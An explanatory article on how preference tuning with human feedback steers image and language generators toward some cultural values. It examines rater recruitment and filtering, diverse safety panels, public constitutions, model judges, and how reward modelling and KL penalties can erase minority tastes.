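# Steering Generative Models Toward Cultural Values with Human Feedback, and When Steering Becomes Imposition

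## What human feedback does to a generative model, and what counts as a cultural value

A generative model is a computer program that produces pictures, stories, video or other creative work in response to a written request. Developers usually train it first on an enormous collection of existing work, most of it from the web. They then show people samples of its output, ask which ones they prefer, and adjust the model until it produces more of what those people liked. This human feedback makes the results more pleasing and often more accurate. It also means that a fairly small number of judges set the standards for everyone who uses the model, including people who would have judged differently.

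A picture of a wedding has to show a particular ceremony, place and style of dress, and all of these belong to some tradition. If a user asks for "a wedding" without naming a tradition, the program has to supply one.

Older image models gave some scenes a Western setting almost every time. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, generated over 16,000 images on 160 topics with two freely available models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and had people label what the images showed. Every wedding from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a Western setting. For pleasant places, such as a beautiful town or city, the Western share was 99 percent in both models. The same requests in Google's image search returned places that were about 62 percent Western, 30 percent Asian and 8 percent Middle Eastern. Search results aren't neutral either, but the gap suggests that the models had narrowed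 the range of what is on the web rather than simply copied it. A few extra words in the request could widen that range. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022) found that a small model drew only Western brides until the researchers added "from diverse cultures."

It seems doubtful that the pictures models draw from a bare noun are generally "neutral, culture-agnostic prototypes", as *Where Culture Fades* (2025) describes them. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial systems that rewrite a user's request before drawing. They submitted 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", once with no country and then for 31 combinations of language and place, and measured how much the rewritten texts differed in meaning. In all three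 systems, the American version was closest to the version with no country. The shared English wording may explain part of this, but German requests came third, ahead of Australian requests in English.

People who object to such defaults want different remedies. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image models, noticed that the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, and most found this a problem. Some accepted that an ambiguous request needs a default and asked only that it not always be Western.

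### The parts of the process

A generator is a model that produces images, text or video from a prompt, the user's written request. During pretraining, an image generator learns from captioned pictures from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until it can produce pictures like those that usually go with a given caption. This training doesn't include human judgments about which pictures are good. The generator at this stage, before any tuning on such judgments, is called the base model, and it tends to reproduce whatever was common in its data.

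Tuning relies on raters, people who judge outputs for training or evaluation. Often a rater sees two wedding pictures for one prompt and picks the better one. The two pictures and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Raters are slow and cost money, so developers usually train a reward model, a second program that predicts raters' judgment of any output as a single number. Preference tuning then changes the generator so that it produces more of what raters preferred. Developers can do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns to repeat what earns a high score, or with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the aim as to "steer" a pretrained model toward outputs that humans prefer.

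Pretraining and tuning therefore affect a model's output in different ways. If most weddings on the web are Western, pretraining makes Western weddings likely. If raters then favour soft light and slim couples, tuning makes those features more likely, however common they were in the data.

### From simulated robots to pictures

The method took its modern form in work on robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot behaviors such as a backflip, for which it is hard to write a formula for success. A person compared pairs of clips of the robot moving, each one to two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict the person's answers. The robot learned to score well on the reward model, and its new movements provided more clips for the person to compare. About an hour of human time was enough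 for the backflip.

In that design, a rater could say that two clips were impossible to compare, and the researchers then left the comparison out of the data. They also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, so some odd answers can count as mistakes. Both choices are sensible for teaching a backflip, but when the subject is culture and people hold different values, an odd answer may be a considered one.

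The method then moved to language models. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback in language systems. The 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that used older kinds of model all aimed to improve tasks such as translation and dialogue, and none aimed to match human values. Later papers pursued goals such as "pro-social" or harmless text, often without saying by whose standard. Almost all of them hired crowdworkers as raters. In at least 13, the authors did part of the work themselves, for example by writing the principles the model was to follow.

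Image models followed in 2023, with modest aims. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people mark some 27,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as good or bad matches for their prompts. They trained a reward model on the marks and used it to tune the generator. The prompts concerned counts, colours and backgrounds, such as two green dogs on a table. Human evaluators found that the tuned model matched prompts up to 47 percent better, with slightly lower image quality. Good-or-bad marks were enough because the criterion was clear. The researchers suggested using rankings for artistic or open-ended requests, but did not attempt such requests themselves. In a later talk, *Learning from Human Feedback for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kimin Lee reported that reinforcement learning beat this simpler procedure on both prompt match and image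 quality.

Preference tuning is now common. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and the video models MovieGen, HunyuanVideo and Wan among those whose developers use it, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) adds the image model Qwen-Image. The amount of feedback has also grown. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around 5 million votes on the outputs of more than 100 image models. Most votes of this kind record only which picture the voter thought was better.

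### Accuracy, taste and norms

A vote between two pictures records a choice but not the reasons for it. Suppose a rater sees two pictures of a Hindu wedding and picks the second. The reason could be accuracy about the culture, if the first picture leaves out the sacred fire. It could be taste, if the second has warmer light. Or it could be norms, meaning ideas of what it is proper to show, if the couple in the first are kissing and the rater thinks a wedding picture should not show that.

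Accuracy differs from taste and norms because it often depends on facts, so someone who knows a ceremony, for example, can check whether a picture shows it correctly. An accurate picture can still be ugly or offend some of the people it depicts.

Early data collection combined different kinds of judgment. The raters for *ImageReward* (2023), one of the first general reward models for images, rated each picture on how well it matched the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures from best to worst. "Fidelity" covered both realism and beauty, and the final ranking also reflected whatever else affected the raters' preferences.

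When researchers ask about each quality separately, they can see which one drives the overall verdict. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) did this in *CulturalFrames*, collecting 10,911 ratings of 3,637 images from raters in ten countries. The overall score was most closely correlated with how well the image matched the prompt, including unstated elements such as the sacred fire (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was 0.45 for image quality and only −0.21 for stereotypes, so stereotypes were only weakly associated with lower overall scores. Nayak and colleagues note that image quality often dominated in earlier studies, which asked people to choose between pictures side by side. *CulturalFrames* also required raters to know the culture in question, so the difference may come from the question, the raters, or both. Even these raters agreed only loosely, with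 agreement scores between 0.28 and 0.36, where 1 is full agreement.

Tuning can change one of these qualities without changing another. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (2023) examined a version of Stable Diffusion that others had tuned on user preferences. Its pictures looked better, but they did not match complicated prompts significantly better. For *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), researchers retrained a reward model without its harmlessness labels and then ran prompts that invite unsafe images. The share of images that a software filter flagged rose from 4.4 to 20.2 percent. This shows that training can separate a norm from taste, but it is little evidence about any human group's norms, because an AI model supplied the labels. A higher score from a reward model may therefore mean that a picture shows a ceremony more correctly,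 looks more polished, or is more decorous.

### Measuring cultural values

A cultural value is a standard of what is good, proper or beautiful that members of a group tend to share and may dispute among themselves. The term covers both taste and norms.

Social scientists have mostly studied cultural values with questionnaires. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main traditions. Milton Rokeach's 1967 Value Survey classified values and linked them to behaviour. Geert Hofstede compared cultures along dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism. Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that appear across cultures but are prioritised differently in each. The World Values Survey places countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression.

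Ventura and colleagues applied this to image models. They reduced the survey question "Do you believe in heaven?" to the single word "heaven" in a prompt, also used other concepts such as "wedding", and compared the pictures across ten languages. This changes what is measured, because the survey records what a person believes, while the picture reflects which images tend to accompany a word.

AI researchers usually work with national averages of survey results, which may not describe anyone. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point question about divorce and the other half answers 9, the mean is 5, a view that no one there holds. Cultures also cross national borders, and one country can contain several. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study with communities in South Asia, participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh objected that image models used India to represent the whole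 region. Participants also described how models left out minorities of class, religion, gender and ethnicity within their own countries, which a model could do even if it closely matched Pakistan's average.

Researchers use language and geography as stand-ins for culture even though they know the limits of doing so. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on culture in language technology, found that 72.8 percent of papers used language as the main stand-in and 22.2 percent used geography. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) defends the practice for the limited purpose of showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly. That seems right, because a country label can help researchers find a large gap in what a model represents but is a poor guide to what should fill it.

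### How alignment research defines values

Papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, seldom define what a value is. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 of these papers. They started with four influential papers, gathered 576 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two of the researchers used a list of questions to review each paper.

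| Finding by Smart and colleagues | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Names no group whose values the model should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Describes values thinly, apart from their social setting | 66% | 53% |
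| Treats values as fixed over time | 53% | 51% |

The last two rows deserve little weight because the annotators agreed on them only about half the time. All four starting papers concern training on human feedback or preferences, so a sample of papers that cite them was likely to favour preferences. That bias is less of a problem for the finding about missing definitions, which also has some support elsewhere. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found definitions of value alignment itself "diverse and often shallow" where authors gave any.

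Some developers have been candid about whose preferences they used. Smart and colleagues quote the 2022 paper on OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which said the procedure matched the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to human values in general.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. A rater may pick the glossier wedding picture in three seconds and, on reflection, think that it trivialises the ceremony. Smart and colleagues would rather start from anthropology, where "values" can mean ideas of "what is ultimately good, proper, or desirable in human life". They are also unpersuaded by recent work on pluralistic alignment, which designs models to represent or serve several conflicting sets of values instead of one average.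 They think it still relies on the same economic view of people as maximisers of preference. That criticism may be too sweeping, because a preference pair can still be evidence of a value if the developer asks the right people a precise enough question.

### Steering and imposition

Steering means deliberately shifting what a generator produces toward chosen values. A base model that draws Western weddings because the web is full of them is biased, but nobody steered it. Preference tuning is steering even when the developer describes the goal as quality, because someone chose the raters and the question they answer. Prompt rewriting, a hidden step in which a deployed system alters the user's prompt before generating, can also steer.

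Steering becomes imposition when the people it binds had no say in the values, cannot see that someone has applied them, or cannot override them. A studio does not impose values when it tunes a generator on its own illustrators' choices, for their own use, and lets them turn the tuning off. Prompt rewriting comes much closer to imposition. Urman and colleagues found that the systems they studied added snow, pines and birches to requests about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics. They also found that users typically cannot turn the rewriting off or see it on the web versions. Imposition is not necessarily wrong. Hardly anyone objects to a filter against sexual images of children, though it binds users who had no say in it and cannot switch it off.

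## Choosing whose judgments to collect

The cheapest raters are people who already use the generator. Midjourney, a commercial image service, offers four pictures for each prompt and records which one the user picks. These choices are plentiful, and they are realistic because users want the pictures for their own use. But the developer may know little about who the users are, and people who leave because they dislike the service's style stop voting. Users of unrelated websites can also contribute without knowing it. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of public documents on six families of language models, Chalkidis (2025) notes that Anthropic first trained its early reward models on up-votes from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange.

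Hiring a crowd gives the developer more control, since it can write instructions, test applicants and ask them about themselves. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, 53 percent of them in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, and three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were White. OpenAI's crowd was more international, but the company favoured applicants whose rankings and judgments of sensitive content matched those of its own researchers. Anthropic kept the workers who produced the most, didn't screen them for agreement, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

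Policy raters are professionals who have learned a set of safety rules. They suit a developer who has already settled the rules and wants consistent judgments. Their judgments can show that a picture breaks a rule, but not that the rule fits the people who will see the picture.

A balanced panel recruits similar numbers of people from several groups, so that a small group's views can be measured separately from the overall average. It costs more, and someone has to choose the groups. Researchers in Montreal narrowed the question to one city and worked with communities there. Developers can also ask the public for written principles instead of ratings, or have an AI model judge outputs in people's place. They often combine these sources.

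### How filters remove dissent

After recruiting people, a developer still decides who may rate and which answers to keep. The image reward model HPSv3 shows how much these decisions can matter. The dataset behind it contains 1.17 million comparisons between pictures (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). Almost 89 percent of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and 56 percent were women. Ma and colleagues consider the age profile an advantage because young people know current fashions, and they write that the ratings capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". They report the annotators' age, gender and occupation but not their nationality.

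Applicants had to pass an entry test. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs of pictures and agreed on an answer about 80 percent of the time. Each applicant saw 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists on at least 16. A test like this screens out careful people with different taste as well as people who click at random.

Between 9 and 19 annotators then compared each pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95 percent went into training (another passage gives the threshold as 90 percent agreement). Confidence could be higher than the share of votes. In one example, eight of nine annotators chose the same picture and the pair received a confidence of 98 percent. A pair could therefore pass despite one dissenter, but not if the annotators were evenly divided. Ma and colleagues present this consensus as a sign of quality, reporting that annotators agreed 76.5 percent of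 the time on average, up from 59.9 percent in the previous version of the dataset.

Ma and colleagues also filtered the photographs before anyone voted on them. They wanted high-quality photographs for comparison, so they collected about 5 million from the web and used an aesthetic scoring model to reduce them to about 58,000. They trained this model themselves because the open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings.

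In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue against a single standard of beauty for image models. They object that this procedure "explicitly discards disagreement", which is where unconventional taste would show up. They describe the procedure correctly but overstate how much of the data it affected. HPSv3 learned from about 1.5 million pairs, and the agreement filter applied to 652,000 of them, or 43 percent. A separate model selected another 250,000 from the older dataset. Half a million pairs, about a third of the total, recorded the choices of users of Midjourney and of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of user preferences. These users took no entry test, and their choices were kept without a panel having to agree.

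It is also unclear why annotators disagreed about the pairs the filter removed. They may split because two pictures are about equally good, and removing such pairs loses very little. But if they split because people from different backgrounds see the same picture differently, the filter removes exactly the information a developer interested in cultural values would want. To tell these cases apart, researchers need many annotators for each picture and some information about each annotator.

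### DIVE, a balanced panel on harmful images

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of judgments about how harmful generated images are. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. The raters judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs from an earlier contest, in which people used innocent-looking prompts to try to get unsafe images from generators. Of the pairs, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence.

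Each rater saw about 50 pairs, and people from 20 to 30 groups rated each pair. They gave two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found the image and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure", for instance if they lacked the cultural background, and explain their ratings in their own words.

Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was related to the raters' demographics. Rastogi and colleagues calculated how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher harm score than a rater from another, adjusting for the raters' other characteristics and the topic of the image. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference between the groups.

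| Comparison in DIVE | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater scores higher than White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Woman scores higher than man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gen Z rater (18 to 27) scores higher than Gen X rater (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The age gap is negligible, though statistically significant. The ethnic gap is modest but real. When rating harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average score of 1.2 and White raters 0.77. The gaps narrow when raters judge harm to other people, perhaps because they then draw on a shared idea of what tends to offend. A developer who wants to find differences between groups should therefore ask people about their own reactions.

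Modest gaps can still change decisions about individual images. Safety checks often rely on three to five raters per image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated such checks by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the bias images, or around 6 percent, that a panel of the remaining raters would probably have passed. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men would have passed.

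Demographic groups explain only a small part of the disagreement, however. Among groups defined by both age and ethnicity, Black Gen Z raters were the most cohesive, but their agreement with one another was only 0.33, compared with 0.24 with everyone else. For many groups the two figures were nearly the same. East Asian Gen X raters agreed less with one another (0.19) than with outsiders (0.23). The way raters were categorized may partly explain this. The East Asian group included people listed as Middle Eastern on Prolific, the recruitment platform, and the South Asian group included Southeast Asians. Still, a panel with one member from each group would miss much of the disagreement, because members of the same group often disagree.

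### What policy raters missed

Five policy raters had already judged each image in DIVE, and a majority of them had called 24 percent of the images unsafe. Of two automatic safety filters, ShieldGemma flagged 25 percent and LlavaGuard 34 percent. The policy raters and both filters missed many of the bias images that the diverse panel flagged. The policy raters did better on sexual and violent images.

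The 24 percent figure is a poor guide to how often policy raters call images unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which these raters had disagreed with each other, or with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. Their counts imply that a majority of policy raters called about 53 percent of images in the full collection unsafe. The comparison also uses the higher of each panel member's two harm scores, which makes the panel look more sensitive. The difference between bias and other kinds of harm is more convincing, because recognising a stereotype often takes knowledge of the people it concerns, while blood and nudity are easier to spot. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so their training and backgrounds are equally possible explanations.

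All the raters on the panel lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least some post-school education. They had also agreed in advance to see harmful content, so the people most upset by such pictures probably did not volunteer. One prompt asked for a Workers' Day celebration in Nigeria, but nobody living there rated the result. DIVE shows that ethnicity and gender matter within two English-speaking countries, and differences between countries could be larger.

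Even this study had a quality check that could flag raters for sincere disagreement. The researchers manually checked for low effort when a rater chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, although a person who is hard to offend might do the same. They left rejected ratings out of their main analysis but kept them in the dataset, so others can check whether the rejections changed the results. That seems better than training only on cases where raters agreed.

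### When the choices are too alike

Raters can only choose between the outputs they see. A rater shown two of the Western weddings from Stable Diffusion 1.5 could not have voted for a Korean one, and recruiting more Korean raters would not have helped.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for language models. In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost always produces secular answers, the raters' votes will show which secular answer they prefer, but not whether they would have preferred one that affirms their faith.

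The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests for things like travel advice or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of a language model, Llama 3.3. The main analysis used the World Values Survey map, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, place their answers on these axes.

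In each of the five countries, a substantial share of people fell in each of the map's four corners. The models' English answers sat almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, and only 41 percent of individuals' scores fell within the models' range. That figure probably overstates the gap somewhat, because the main analysis left out every case in which a person chose Llama's default answer, and because people chose among answers written to differ, while the models answered freely. But when the researchers drew four answers from a model, as a developer would for a rating task, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one, depending on the case. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

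To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for "four responses that represent diverse values" all at once, instead of drawing four answers independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

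They then tested whether it affects what a model can learn. They took requests from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with diverse raters, and tried to tune two Llama models toward each end of the two axes. With ordinary candidate responses, the tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With candidates that one model had produced by the new method, the tuned models beat the originals around 70 to 90 percent of the time. The new method improved results for both DPO and reinforcement learning.

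GPT-4o decided each contest by judging which answer was closer to the target value. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 86 percent of the time for the traditional-secular axis and 78 percent for the other axis. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of candidates limits what tuning can teach, but it doesn't show that traditional users would like the tuned models. The remedy is also limited, because the raters now depend on one model's version of "diverse values" and never see anything it leaves out.

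Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how their judgments differed. The method should also work for image generators, for instance by asking for images of four weddings from different traditions, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on text.

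### Asking the public for principles

Written principles are easier to read and dispute than votes without reasons, which is why *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers them more transparent than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model produces and revises training examples according to a list of principles called a constitution, and AI judgments replace much of the human rating. Whoever writes the constitution then has much of the influence that raters had.

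In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write a constitution. The invitation read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region but not necessarily by race, which the survey company could not track. It also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot.

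Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a duty to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

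The organisers grouped participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. To favour statements that both groups supported, they scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 75 percent in the other scored 0.71, just under the cut-off of 0.723. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that such a process is still a kind of majority rule. The two-group rule answers part of this objection, since a large group could not just outvote the other. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection, and a principle that mattered greatly to one group but that the other disliked was likely to be dropped. Other ways of combining votes would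 have produced a different constitution.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. The public's rules therefore changed the model's behavior, but it is unclear how closely the model followed them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

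The exercise apparently had little effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. Chalkidis thinks this principle "most likely" came from the exercise, in which participants had asked for AI that understands and adapts to people with disabilities.

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write rules. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a further exercise that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. They had to read English but could give their explanations in their own language. Like Zhang and colleagues,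 OpenAI made sure the answers differed. Three reflected different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To derive possible changes from these disagreements, OpenAI used a model to search for patterns and had a researcher read the responses. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

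The participants had advisory influence at most. They never read the whole Model Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also acknowledges that it was less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy. It had reasons for caution, since a person ranking four answers isn't thinking about mass political persuasion. But the public was mostly limited to adjusting the details of a document whose main principles OpenAI had already written.

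### Model judges in place of people

Once a developer has written principles, an AI model can apply them to millions of outputs at little cost. But its judgments may differ from those of the people it replaces, and may match some people's judgments more closely than others'.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this on the DIVE images with Gemma, a small open model. They asked it to score each image for harm and compared its scores with those of each of the 30 groups. The average rank correlation was 0.024, close to zero. When they told the model to take the view of a particular group, such as Black Gen Z women, the correlation rose to 0.23. Adding examples of human ratings did not raise it further.

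The improvement may not mean that the model can adopt a group's perspective, because the instructions also differed in another way. The version without a group asked for a score between 0 and 4 without explaining which end meant harmful, while the version with a group explained this. Some or all of the improvement may come from that explanation. The correlations were also similar for every ethnic group, between 0.22 and 0.25, which suggests better general performance more than skill at imitating any particular group. A larger model might do much better, but the low agreement among the people themselves limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

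Model judges do better on narrower tasks. GPT-4o, for example, identified which of two answers was more traditional or more secular with 80 to 91 percent accuracy on answers that Zhang and colleagues prepared. Recognising a value that someone has defined is easier than predicting how a group will react to a picture. This favours using model judges to apply standards that people have chosen, and counts against using them to find out what a group values.

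Even then, the judge has to interpret the standard. OpenAI warns that its Model Spec can support different rankings depending on which model applies it. Its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the 80 percent agreement with the public may therefore reflect the preferences of earlier raters rather than the text of the Model Spec. No one has published those raters' names or backgrounds, and they can still influence a model after a written document has officially replaced them.

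Language model developers now rely much more on principles and AI feedback than they used to. Chalkidis, whose survey covers documents up to September 2025, finds a growing reliance on training data that models generate themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Developers still use human raters, and Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention paid workers who choose between outputs. But developers now disclose much less about these people. OpenAI published the nationalities and ages of its 40 InstructGPT contractors, while Chalkidis found no comparable information for GPT-4 or its successors. It is therefore impossible to say what share of the feedback still comes from people.

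Image generators remain more dependent on human votes. Even the 2026 frontier system that adds rewards based on written rubrics relies on millions of them. That may be because many rules about harm or honesty can be put into words, while it is much harder to explain why one wedding picture is lovelier than another.

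## Turning judgments into a score and tuning the generator to it

A reward model turns raters' votes into scores, and tuning then pushes the generator toward outputs that score higher. These steps can change the balance between tastes even when the developer has chosen the raters well.

### From votes to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score, r, and makes a rater's choice depend on the gap between two scores:

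P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two pictures have the same score, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If picture A scores 1 point higher, the rater picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every picture for a prompt would leave these probabilities the same.

To fit the scores, the developer checks what probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice in each preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual penalty for errors, or loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen picture a 90 percent chance, and 2.3 if it gave the picture a 10 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

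The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each picture has one score that holds for all raters, and it treats disagreement as random. Suppose 60 percent of votes favour a painted style of wedding picture over a photographic one. Every rater might pick the painted style six times in ten, or 60 percent of raters might always prefer paintings while the rest always prefer photographs. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases. The formula also rules out cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although these can arise when a developer pools groups with different tastes.

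### How far to move from the base model

If a developer tuned the generator only for the highest average score, the best strategy would be to produce the top-scoring output every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51 percent of raters and the other by 49 percent. A model that maximises reward alone would always give the first.

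Developers usually subtract a penalty to prevent this, so that the generator maximises:

average reward − β × divergence from the base model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over the tuned generator's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how strongly movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the outputs lose their variety.

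This objective has an exact solution:

tuned probability is proportional to base probability × exp(r/β)

(Some papers, such as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write β the other way up, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

Take the two wedding styles again, and suppose the base model produces each half the time. Since 60 percent of raters prefer the painted style, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β = 1, the solution multiplies the odds of a painted picture by exp(0.405), which is 1.5, and the generator paints 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by exp(4.05), which is about 58, and the generator paints about 98 percent of the time. The same calculation for other majorities gives these shares for the more popular style:

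| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75 to 25 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A taste that 40 percent of raters share can therefore almost vanish from the generator's output. No rater asked for that, since they only chose between pairs of pictures and never said how often each style should appear. More votes or a better reward model would not help, because the reward model in this example is already perfectly accurate.

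As Xiao and colleagues point out, the output matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the base model starts out even. Suppose the base model produces photographs 90 percent of the time. The painted style that most raters prefer then appears in only 14 percent of pictures with β = 1, but in 87 percent with β = 0.1. A strong penalty preserves the base model's bias, while a weak one overrides it and exaggerates the majority's taste. A β between these values would give exactly 60 percent here, but it would be wrong for a prompt with a different starting balance.

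The generator should not always match the split. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should not repeat a misconception half the time just because half of people believe it. Likewise, if one rater in ten overlooks a missing sacred fire, the generator should not leave the fire out of one wedding in ten. The argument for matching is strongest in matters of taste, where the minority has not made a mistake.

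For cases where matching is the aim, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for departing from the base model with a term that rewards variety. In theory, the output then matches the reward model's preferences exactly. The plain version did not produce natural language, so they applied the term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the base model. This restricted version reduced their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on the language model Llama-2-7B. They did not try it on images.

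Later theoretical work also attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the generator towards less variety and that the penalty only counteracts this. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a weak penalty makes a narrow range of outputs the correct solution, so successful training can itself reduce a generator's variety.

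It is hard to tell from a published β how much a generator narrows, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and reward models use very different scales. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, but these values are not necessarily as alarming as they look next to the table.

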